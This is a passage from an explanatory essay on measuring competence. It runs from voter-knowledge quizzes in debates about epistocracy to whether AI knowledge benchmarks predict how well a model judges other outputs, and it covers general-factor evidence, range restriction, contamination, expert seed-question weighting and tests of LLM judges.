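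Brennan responds to both parts of the demographic objection in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018). On fairness, he argues that a concern for fair procedures doesn't lead to equal votes for everyone, since drawing one voter's name from a hat would also give everyone the same chance of deciding. On harm, he argues that some forms of epistocracy avoid the objection.

Brennan has in mind a particular system, "enlightened preference voting", in which everyone votes, provides their personal details and takes a quiz. The government then uses a method like Althaus's to calculate what the public would have chosen if it were fully informed. In the welfare example, the programme would pass with 60%. Brennan also points out that democracies have a demographic problem of their own, because advantaged people are more likely to vote. On the blog 200-Proof Liberals (2020), he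 ranked eight voting systems by how well they avoid giving advantaged voters extra power. Enlightened preference voting came first and ordinary voluntary voting fourth.

On this measure, Brennan's own ranking puts Mill's proposal to give extra votes to people who know more seventh, below the democracy it would replace. Enlightened preference voting does better only if the statistical model correctly estimates what people would want if they knew more. If the quiz score is a proxy for people's friends, newspapers or aims, the government would be changing election results to reflect those instead of knowledge.

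The political scientist Arthur Lupia doubts that the quizzes measure competence at all. In *How Elitism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence* (2006), he argues that academics and journalists choose questions that matter to people like themselves. A voter can choose well without knowing the name of the Chief Justice. Lupia considers voters competent if they make the choice they would have made with the best available information, however they arrive at it. Someone who follows a party label may well do that.

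Prior and Lupia showed in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* that the scores also depend on effort. In a survey of over 1,200 Americans, paying people for correct answers or giving them extra time raised the number of correct answers by 11% to 24%. A low score can therefore mean that someone couldn't recall a fact on the spot or didn't care enough to try.

Defenders of the quizzes say that Lupia misunderstands what the quizzes are for. Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that serious researchers have long known that these facts are neither necessary nor sufficient for voting well. Ahlstrom-Vij compares a quiz question to a medical test. Knowing that the House of Commons has more than 100 members doesn't make anyone a competent voter, but people who follow politics usually know it and others often don't. The information effects are also evidence against Lupia's view that party labels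 are enough. If labels were enough, people with low scores would vote like otherwise similar people with high scores.

That defence works better for a survey than for an election. Quiz questions stop identifying the people who follow politics once others have a reason to learn the answers. If quiz scores affected elections, parties would teach their supporters the answers, and the model used in enlightened preference voting would then count those supporters' views as informed. Brennan accepts that people could abuse a competence test, as officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. He replies that people abuse every political system and that his proposal excludes nobody.

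Decisions made in bad faith also violate his principle, but a quiz can't detect bad faith. A voter who knows exactly how a policy will hurt a minority, and supports it for that reason, can get a perfect score.

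## Why would a test of narrow facts predict judgement, and when does it stop?

One question on Humanity's Last Exam is how many tendons support a bone in a hummingbird's tail. It has one right answer, which a model can find without weighing one consideration against another, so knowing it seems to have little to do with judging anything. The developer with the chemistry tutor needs a judge that can weigh such considerations. One answer may be correct but use a method the student hasn't learned, while another contains a rounding error but explains the idea well. The judge has to decide how much the error matters for this student. Such questions have no answer key, so knowledge benchmarks leave them out.

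Making a test harder can make it a worse predictor of judgement. Once models can answer the questions most educated people can, test makers have to look for rarer facts and narrower specialities. A top score then requires knowledge of hundreds of specialities, most of which a given judge will never need.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this critique. In this study, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% scored at least some answers by whether they exactly matched a key. The paper also discusses content validity, which is whether a test covers all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure. For example, the maths competition AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore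 wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

The critique is right that a knowledge benchmark has very little content validity as a test of judgement, but that doesn't mean its score can't predict judgement.

### How a test can predict something it doesn't resemble

Knowledge and judgement could be related through a general factor, a single underlying ability that accounts for much of the correlation between different tests. Similarly, the number of push-ups people can do is a fair guide to how fast they can climb ten flights of stairs. The two exercises use different muscles, but both depend on general fitness.

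Suppose a knowledge benchmark correlates at 0.9 with the general factor, judging correlates at 0.8 with it, and the two have nothing else in common. They then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, so the benchmark would predict judging well even if the judge never used the facts it tests. But if judging correlated at only 0.3 with the factor, the benchmark's correlation with judging would be 0.27.

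In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed a general factor to explain this. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), this factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

Models show a similar and often stronger pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten common benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs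 in different categories, so a benchmark in another category predicts a model's ranking nearly as well as one in the same category.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23% of the possible scores were available. They hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the rest. The best predictions came from describing each model with two numbers. One reflects overall strength, and stronger models tend to do better on all 133 benchmarks. The other shows whether a model is relatively better at coding and long documents or at competition maths and web research.

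Scores on five benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. Three of the five, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, consist of specialised questions. Tests like these evidently help predict performance on very different tasks, such as writing software.

There is also evidence that knowledge benchmarks measure more than recall. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in much the same way. The researchers also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, giving each model either one ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. When one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, using separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale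 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The improvement was slightly larger, 0.016, when both benchmarks tested reasoning.

Most of the tests in these analyses have models answer questions, write code or use tools, so the analyses don't show how strongly judging depends on the general factor. The comparisons of models as solvers and judges give more direct evidence. In one, the correlation between models' scores on a general quiz and their agreement with people's preferences was 0.87.

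### What the general factor might be

Part of the general factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2023 does worse than a model from 2026 at almost everything, so nearly any two tests will rank them in the same order. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks therefore tend to correlate more strongly when they cover models released over a long period.

Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied open models' scores on varied reasoning and language tasks. Standard factor analysis produced a dominant factor that seemed to be little more than a proxy for size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, and those abilities, together with random error, determine the scores. This model had no dominant factor and fitted the data better after accounting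 for complexity. It also predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an existing method that doesn't allow for random error.

If size is the main cause of both factual knowledge and good judgement, a knowledge benchmark will distinguish large models from small ones but be less useful for comparing models of the same size. The Korean study's results fit this. Even so, many leading developers don't publish the size of their models, so a benchmark score may be the best available substitute.

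Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves performance on every task. In the contingent case, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

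In the deep case, a model that improves at science questions should become a better judge without any special training. In the contingent case, it becomes a better judge only if its developer also works on judging. A knowledge benchmark would then predict judging only because developers that invest heavily in knowledge tend to invest heavily in judging too, and a developer that cared only about science scores could raise them without improving its model's judging.

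Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent explanation. After allowing for general capability, Claude models tended to do better than others at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced maths, which fits what is publicly known about Anthropic's priorities. The experiments described earlier, in which small models became much better judges after training in judging, are also evidence for this explanation.

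### When every candidate scores near the top

Even a strong general factor may not help a developer choose among the best models, because correlations weaken among candidates with similar scores, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose knowledge and judging have a correlation of *r* across all models, and each has a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of 1. Knowledge then accounts for *r*² of the variation in judging, and everything else accounts for 1 − *r*². Now take a group of models whose knowledge scores have a standard deviation of only *u*. The variation in judging that comes from knowledge shrinks to *r*²*u*², but the variation from everything else stays the same. The correlation within the group is

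*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If *r* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.3, the correlation is 0.24 / √0.4176, or about 0.37. The table shows other values of *u* with *r* still at 0.8. The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Spread of knowledge scores, compared with all models (*u*) | Correlation with judging | Pairs in which the model with the higher knowledge score is the better judge |
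|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 54% |

If knowledge scores have a standard deviation of 20 points among all models and 2 points among the leading ones, *u* is 0.1. Choosing the higher-scoring of two leading models is then only slightly better than tossing a coin.

The leading models differ little in knowledge, so which of them judges best depends mostly on other differences, such as how they handle long answers or follow a rubric. Knowledge still matters just as much to each judge, so a developer would be wrong to conclude that a weak model judges just as well. It is sensible to use knowledge scores to exclude weak candidates, but they are a poor way to choose among the rest.

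The formula assumes that an extra point on the benchmark means as much at the top of the range as elsewhere. It may mean less there, because luck can easily account for small differences. A model that would get 95% right in the long run could score anywhere from about 92% to 98% on a 198-question test such as GPQA Diamond. But an extra point could also mean more, since going from 94% to 97% halves the errors.

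Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions have the same limitation. An error of four points is small when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but only about one point separated first place from fourth in the last Vals AI ranking on GPQA Diamond. Their method ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly, but only with a five-point allowance for close scores.

Range restriction can also make a general factor seem to disappear. Krakauer compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. Among models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.90, and one factor accounted for 92% of the variation. Among models from September 2024 onwards, many of which reason at length before answering, the figures were 0.43 and 64%. Krakauer suggests that models have become more specialised, but the later group contains only four models. According to the formula, range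 restriction alone would also lower the correlation from 0.90 to 0.43 if the later models' scores had slightly less than a quarter of the earlier spread.

### Exams made for people

A student who can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can almost certainly recognise one. Teachers can test understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

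In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that an exam made for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do. A model that can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would may answer the exam question correctly without understanding the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

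"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at writing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples when deciding whether each one fitted the concept. The paper reports this as a 55% failure rate because it uses a scale on which guessing counts as 100%.

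Classifying an example is a correctness judgement, so this result applies directly to judges. A model can state a rule correctly and then misapply it when judging an example. But Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people do the same. They argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. That is plausible for rhymes but less so for the psychology examples, which came from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy probably couldn't reliably spot it in a stranger's account of a quarrel.

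The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. In another experiment, models had to write an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. But o3-mini got about a third of its marks wrong when it had to write new questions on topics from MMLU, answer them, including slight errors in some answers on purpose, and then mark the answers.

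When someone passes a hard exam, we also assume they can do easy things, so we don't check whether a physics professor can count coffee mugs. Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether we can assume the same of models. Its 544 tasks come in groups of four close variants. One task is to count the mugs without steam at the front of a picture.

The top five models did much worse when they had to be right every time than on single tries. The best of the 18 models reached only 92.4% by the stricter standard. All of the top five could solve every group at least some of the time, so they had the ability but didn't use it consistently.

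These results probably exaggerate how unreliable a judge of text would be. Kelly and colleagues built the test from tasks that at least one of five models had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual tasks. But a judge that is 97% accurate will still give 300 wrong verdicts on ten thousand answers, and an ordinary benchmark score doesn't show whether it would repeat those mistakes. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can remove many of the mistakes that vary between tries, but not those the judge makes every time.

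### Leaked questions

Contamination happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. A person can memorise leaked exam questions too, but a model is more likely than most candidates to have seen them, because its training data includes a large part of the internet.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8%, the results contained the correct answer and a substantial part of the question's wording. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Six models' average accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points. It fell by 19.8 points each on law and moral scenarios, so memorised wording may inflate scores most in two of the subjects where judgement seems to matter most.

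The evidence for that is weak. Each subject had only about 17 questions, and GPT-4o may have made some of them harder or changed their meaning. The results by subject also imply an average drop of 11.5 points, not 7.0. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing, so something probably went wrong when the researchers collected its answers.

Reddy M and Karmakar also report signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions, but this figure is probably much too high. It includes cases in which a model filled in a missing word, which language models can often do for sentences that were not in their training data. The models also reproduced a hidden wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time, which is stronger evidence of memorisation. Some of those options may have been easy to guess, but a model is unlikely to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong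 answer unless the question was in its training data.

Contamination makes a score less useful for choosing a judge, because memorised answers don't help a judge assess new outputs. It matters most when candidates have similar scores, since a few leaked questions can change their ranking. Bean and colleagues point out that a popular benchmark can become misleading even if no questions leak. Developers keep the training methods that raise its score, and some of those methods may improve the score more than the ability the test is supposed to measure.

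### What the audits found

Many benchmark makers present no evidence that their tests measure what they are supposed to (construct validity). Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented such evidence, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks and those that companies publish.

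*BenchMIRT* (September 2026), from the research institute Ai2, audits benchmarks question by question. It uses 100 models' results on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones on each underlying ability. The method had no information about what the benchmarks were supposed to measure, but it found two main abilities, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning.

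Ai2 had chosen six benchmarks of general reasoning, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and ten of safety, which makes finding those two abilities less surprising. A different selection might have produced different abilities. The result still shows that the general factor has limits, since a high score on MMLU-Pro is poor evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests.

Some safety benchmarks turned out to measure mainly reasoning. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at noticing that information is missing. Ai2 found that BBQ was much more closely related to general reasoning than to safety, and Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more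 strongly related to reasoning benchmarks than to other tests of bias.

Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked models differently. Benchmarks of ethics, bias and privacy correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. Safety may have many parts that vary independently, so weak correlations don't prove that the tests are bad. But a developer who needs a judge of bias can't assume that a model that scores well on one bias benchmark will do well on another.

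How a benchmark is scored also affects which models do well on it. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). Whether two tests both used an AI judge to score answers was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Many of the tests with AI judges were refusal tests, so the analysis may not completely separate the effect of the scoring method from the effect of what was tested. Still, a developer who chooses a judge by its score on an AI-scored test may partly be choosing the model whose answers another AI judge rates highly.

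These audits compare benchmarks with one another. They can show that a test measures something other than its name suggests, but not whether its scores predict how well models judge. To find that out, researchers have to compare the scores with the models' judging performance.

### The expert judgement in hard questions

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) partly defend knowledge benchmarks. As models improve, they answer all the easy questions correctly, so only the hard ones still distinguish the best models. Writing hard questions takes scarce expert judgement, because the writer has to work out what models will still find difficult and make sure that the question has an answer others can check.

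Esposito and Zhang express this as a formula for how well a question distinguishes between leading models:

discriminating power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

Here the function φ is highest when the question's difficulty matches the leading models' capability, and falls when the question is so easy that they all get it right or so hard that they all get it wrong. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or become predictable. An exposure of 0.5 halves the question's value. Hard questions probably leak less, because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer people copy them.

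This is a good reason to compare leading models on new, hard questions instead of saturated tests. A harder test can measure the remaining differences in ability more accurately, though it can't make them larger.

This defence is a weaker reply to the critique that the tests reward narrow expertise. Even if an expert needs excellent judgement to write a question, a model may only need to remember a fact to answer it. A historian could think carefully about which events models are likely to confuse and then ask for the date of an obscure treaty. The defence works better when finding the answer also takes judgement. For example, a medical question might include a dozen test results, of which only two matter, and the model has to decide which two. Such a question still has a single right answer, so it can't test whether a judge gives sensible weight to considerations that experts disagree about.

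Esposito and Zhang also argue that the cost of replacing hard questions rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can write them. A developer with only a few hours of an expert's time may therefore learn more by having the expert check some of a candidate judge's verdicts than by having the expert write more hard questions.

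## What test would show that a judge is competent?

The most direct way to test a judge is to give it cases like the ones it will have to judge, where the tester knows the answers and the judge doesn't. Researchers who depend on expert opinion have tested experts this way for decades. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how common antibiotic-resistant infections will be in ten years. It asks ten specialists, gets ten different estimates, and has to decide which specialists to trust.

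Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed a method for this, called the classical model, in the 1980s. Experts answer the questions the client cares about, along with some seed questions from the same field, whose answers the tester knows or will soon know but the experts do not. The tester scores the experts on the seed questions and gives the better ones more weight on the real questions. Analysts have used the method more than 80 times, on subjects ranging from food poisoning to volcanic eruptions. For example, in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* (2019), Colson, Megiddo and colleagues asked specialists in four European countries about future resistance rates and scored them on ten seed questions based on surveillance data.

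### Scoring experts on seed questions

Experts in the classical model have to state how uncertain they are. For each quantity, an expert typically gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest.

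The calibration score measures how well the actual shares fit. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the share of true values that fell into interval *i*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* the expected share. The mismatch is

*D* = Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* × ln(*s<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>*)

With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*ND*. This is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were all accurate would do this badly or worse. The table shows two experts who each answered ten seed questions.

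| Expert | Shares in the four intervals | *D* | 2*ND* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.751 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Expert A did as well as possible with ten questions, since 45% of ten isn't a whole number. Expert B was badly overconfident. B's ranges should have contained the true value for nine of the ten questions but did so for only four.

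An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The tester first sets a scoring range that covers every expert's estimates and the true value, plus a margin of 10%. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the share of that range taken up by interval *i*, the information score for one question is

Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* × ln(*p<sub>i</sub>* / *r<sub>i</sub>*)

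*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a real seed question: of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016, how many were positive? The answer is 200. If the scoring range runs from 0 to 1,000, an expert who gives 100, 200 and 400 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles gets an information score of 0.88, while one who gives 50, 400 and 900 gets 0.03.

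The tester averages an expert's information scores over the questions and multiplies the average by the expert's calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. In practice, calibration affects the weight much more than information does, because it varies far more between experts. Expert B would need an information score over 400 times as high as Expert A's to get the same weight.

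The salmonella question is scored differently from a trivia question. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the method for foodborne disease, explains that experts aren't expected to know the answers to seed questions, but should be able to give ranges that contain most of the answers. SimpleQA gives no credit for knowing roughly where the answer lies or how far off an estimate might be. Testers also choose seed questions that resemble the real ones, and often take the answers from unpublished data, so memorising facts helps little.

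Seed questions still have factual answers, so they can show whether a specialist estimates infection rates well, but not whether they would set sensible priorities for a health budget.

### Do seed questions identify better experts?

The true answers to the real questions usually arrive too late to check the method, if they arrive at all, so researchers use cross-validation. They set the experts' weights using some of the seed questions and test the weighted panel on the others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, using 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights. The weighted panel had a better combined score than an equally weighted panel in 26 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted panel scored better in 42.

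The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the weighted panels had an average calibration score of 0.43, slightly below the 0.54 of the equally weighted ones. (A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.) But in one study, called San Diego, the weighted panel did worse no matter how many questions the researchers used to set the weights.

Earlier critics had found less support for weighting. Robert Clemen checked 14 studies by leaving out one seed question at a time, and weighting did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

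Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so the weighted panel gives tails a 50% chance. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the panel gives tails only a 32% chance when it has to predict the missing tail. The same happens in reverse if one of the heads is left out. The argument is sound, but Cooke invented the method, and the main test uses the same score that sets the weights. It is therefore reassuring that Eggstaff and colleagues found the weighted panel's middle estimate was also closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons.

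Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times to create imaginary experts. The real experts' average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so a panel chosen by credentials alone will usually include many people whose stated confidence is unreliable.

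*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether experts' reputations predict their accuracy. In six workshops, 123 specialists in fields such as public health and frog biology rated how well they and the others would do on questions about their subject, then answered five to ten of those questions. The specialists agreed closely about who the best experts were, and their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.68 to 0.94 with their colleagues' ratings of them. In some workshops, most of the specialists had met only that day and had heard a one-minute introduction from each person.

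Those ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between an expert's status and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 on the first attempt, and from −0.12 to 0.47 after the group had discussed the questions. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but the groups were small and most of the correlations were positive. Their average, weighted by group size, is about 0.18, close to the correlation between political knowledge and forecasting accuracy in the Good Judgment tournament. So status may be a weak clue, but it can't identify the best person in a room, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that only testing can.

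*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* had similar results with 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their titles, ages and employers made no clear difference to their performance, although those who had published were somewhat better calibrated.

### Check questions for paid raters

Companies that pay people to rate AI outputs use a simpler version of seed questions. They mix items with known answers into the ordinary work without telling the raters which ones they are. If 5% of the items have known answers, a rater who does 200 items has answered about ten of them.

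Check questions are good at catching raters who click at random or have misunderstood the instructions. They can also catch someone who starts carefully and gets careless, which a qualification test can't do because raters take it once and know it is important. But ten questions give only a rough estimate of how accurate a rater is. Suppose each question has two possible answers and raters must get eight right. Someone who guesses will pass about 5% of the time, but someone who is right 80% of the time will fail about 32% of the time. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 28, the guesser passes less than 1% of the time and the good rater fails about 4% of the time.

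The more serious problem is that a company tends to choose easy questions as checks, because it needs answers that raters can't reasonably dispute. A rater who can spot a reply in the wrong language may still approve a fluent chemistry answer with a sign error halfway through. The experiment with radiologists described earlier shows how misleading easy checks can be, since experience made almost no difference until the AI's suggestion was wrong. To find raters who can catch such errors, the company has to include convincing wrong answers among the checks.

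Qualification tests and check questions can also select for agreement with the company. If the "known answer" to a question about tone is only what the client's staff prefer, a rater with a different but reasonable view will fail. That is fine if the company wants raters to apply its own policy, but the raters who pass will agree with one another more than the public would, and people may mistake that agreement for evidence that the policy is right.

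### Testing an AI judge on the task itself

For an AI judge, the equivalent of seed questions is a set of outputs like those it will judge, labelled by people the developer has reason to trust. The developer with the chemistry tutor could take a random sample of the tutor's answers, have two chemists mark each one separately, and have them discuss the answers on which they differ. Each candidate judge would then mark the same answers. If the developer adjusts the judge's prompt, the final test needs examples that weren't used in making the adjustments. The developer can use public tests such as JudgeBench to find candidates, but the questions and errors in them may be quite unlike the tutor's.

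A single accuracy figure can hide a serious weakness. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight separate scores for judges that choose between two answers. Four measure whether the judge notices an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Three measure whether it still chooses correctly when someone polishes the style, pads the worse answer or swaps the order of the answers. The last measures whether its explanation supports its verdict.

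The table shows some of the results for 139 hard pairs, as percentages. A judge that guessed would score about 50% in the first three columns and 25% in the last.

| Judge | All pairs | Invented facts | Missing qualifications | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 36.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3 | 71.8 | 38.3 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 66.7 | 38.3 | 65.7 |
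| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1 | 76.9 | 33.3 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 42.3 | 36.7 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1 | 26.9 | 51.7 | 38.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall, but when one answer left out a qualification, it chose that answer more often than the complete one. In chemistry, that could mean preferring an answer that says the pressure of a gas doubles when its volume halves, without adding that the temperature has to stay the same. Li and colleagues point out that the two best judges of omissions were among the three worst overall. But both scored close to chance on omissions, so they may not have been any good at noticing them. The test also had only 30 pairs of answers with an omission, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on them runs from 23% to 52%. The newest models could do better.

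Judges ranked similarly across six benchmarks when scored on whether they chose correctly with the answers in both orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. Rankings by sensitivity to errors carried over only partly to other tests. A developer can therefore make some use of published results on order, but has to test whether a judge detects the errors that matter in the developer's own task.

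### How an accurate judge can scramble a ranking

Developers often use a judge to rank models rather than for its individual verdicts. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, studied how well judges do this. They recorded 931 attempts by AI agents to do tasks on Android phones, such as creating a folder, and had graduate students mark each attempt as a success or a failure. They then tested 30 judges, combining six judging methods with five models. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

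The recordings came from four agents on six sets of tasks, giving 24 success rates to rank. For each judge, Wang and colleagues calculated ranking fidelity, the rank correlation between the judge's ranking of the 24 and the students' ranking. Judges with a higher F1 usually had higher ranking fidelity (a correlation of 0.90), as did judges with higher accuracy (0.89). The share of approvals that were right, which is one part of F1, had no relationship with ranking fidelity on its own, because a judge can score well on it by approving only the most obvious successes.

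These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, since both measures come from the same recordings. The researchers got better evidence that such tests are useful by choosing the most accurate judge on five sets of tasks and trying it on the sixth. The chosen judge always ranked in the top nine of the 30, and was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge on the sixth set.

Accuracy can still mislead, because judges with similar accuracy can differ widely in ranking fidelity. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 79.0% of the time but had a ranking fidelity of only 0.69, while one based on Qwen2.5 72B was right 80.1% of the time and had a fidelity of 0.92. The Claude judge was strict and missed a third of the successes, while the Qwen judge was lenient and approved about 40% of the failures.

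Strictness doesn't scramble a ranking if it applies equally to every agent. Suppose a judge approves a share *t* of successes and a share *f* of failures. An agent with a true success rate *q* will then appear to have a rate of

*f* + (*t* − *f*) × *q*

As long as *t* is larger than *f*, and both are the same for every agent, better agents still get higher rates. The gaps between the rates shrink, so chance can more easily change the order. But they shrink to about 60% of their true size for both the Claude and the Qwen judge, so this can't explain why one ranking was so much worse.

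The remaining explanation, apart from luck, is that the Claude judge made more errors about some agents than about others. In this invented example, a judge marks 100 attempts by each of two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 60 | 50 |
| Successes the judge approves | 33 | 40 |
| Failures the judge approves | 2 | 3 |
| Total approvals | 35 | 43 |
| Correct verdicts | 71 | 87 |

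The judge is right 79% of the time on average, but ranks the worse agent first. This could happen if agent A tended to finish a task and then move to another screen. Judges based on GPT-5-mini made this kind of mistake. In one case, an agent created the right folder and then left it. The judges saw no folder in the last screenshot, so they marked the attempt as a failure. A developer can check for this by calculating a judge's error rate for each model it ranks.

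The most harmful kind of error also depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. Wang and colleagues trained agents with different judges deciding which attempts to reward. Two of the judges were equally accurate on the agents' tasks, at 88.8%, but one approved fewer failures. The agent trained with that judge succeeded on 42.6% of the easier tasks, compared with 39.9% for the other agent. This fits the idea that rewarding failures does more damage than missing successes, but the evidence is weak because the two agents performed equally well on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

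### Could the AI replace one of the human raters?

When there is no answer key, a developer can ask whether the AI judge is at least as good as a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this, which requires at least three people to rate the same 50 to 100 items.

The tester leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the AI or that person agrees more closely with the other people. Suppose the AI is closer on 20 of 100 items, the person is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. The AI's lead is too small to rule out chance. But AI ratings are cheaper, so the test allows the AI to be slightly worse. With an allowance of ten percentage points, the AI clearly does well enough to "win" against this person. After a correction for running several tests, the AI passes if it wins against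 at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. This is limited evidence for AI judges, because only one of several models and prompts had to pass on each dataset. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the combinations tested with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best of five prompts for each. Whether a model passed depended mostly on the task.

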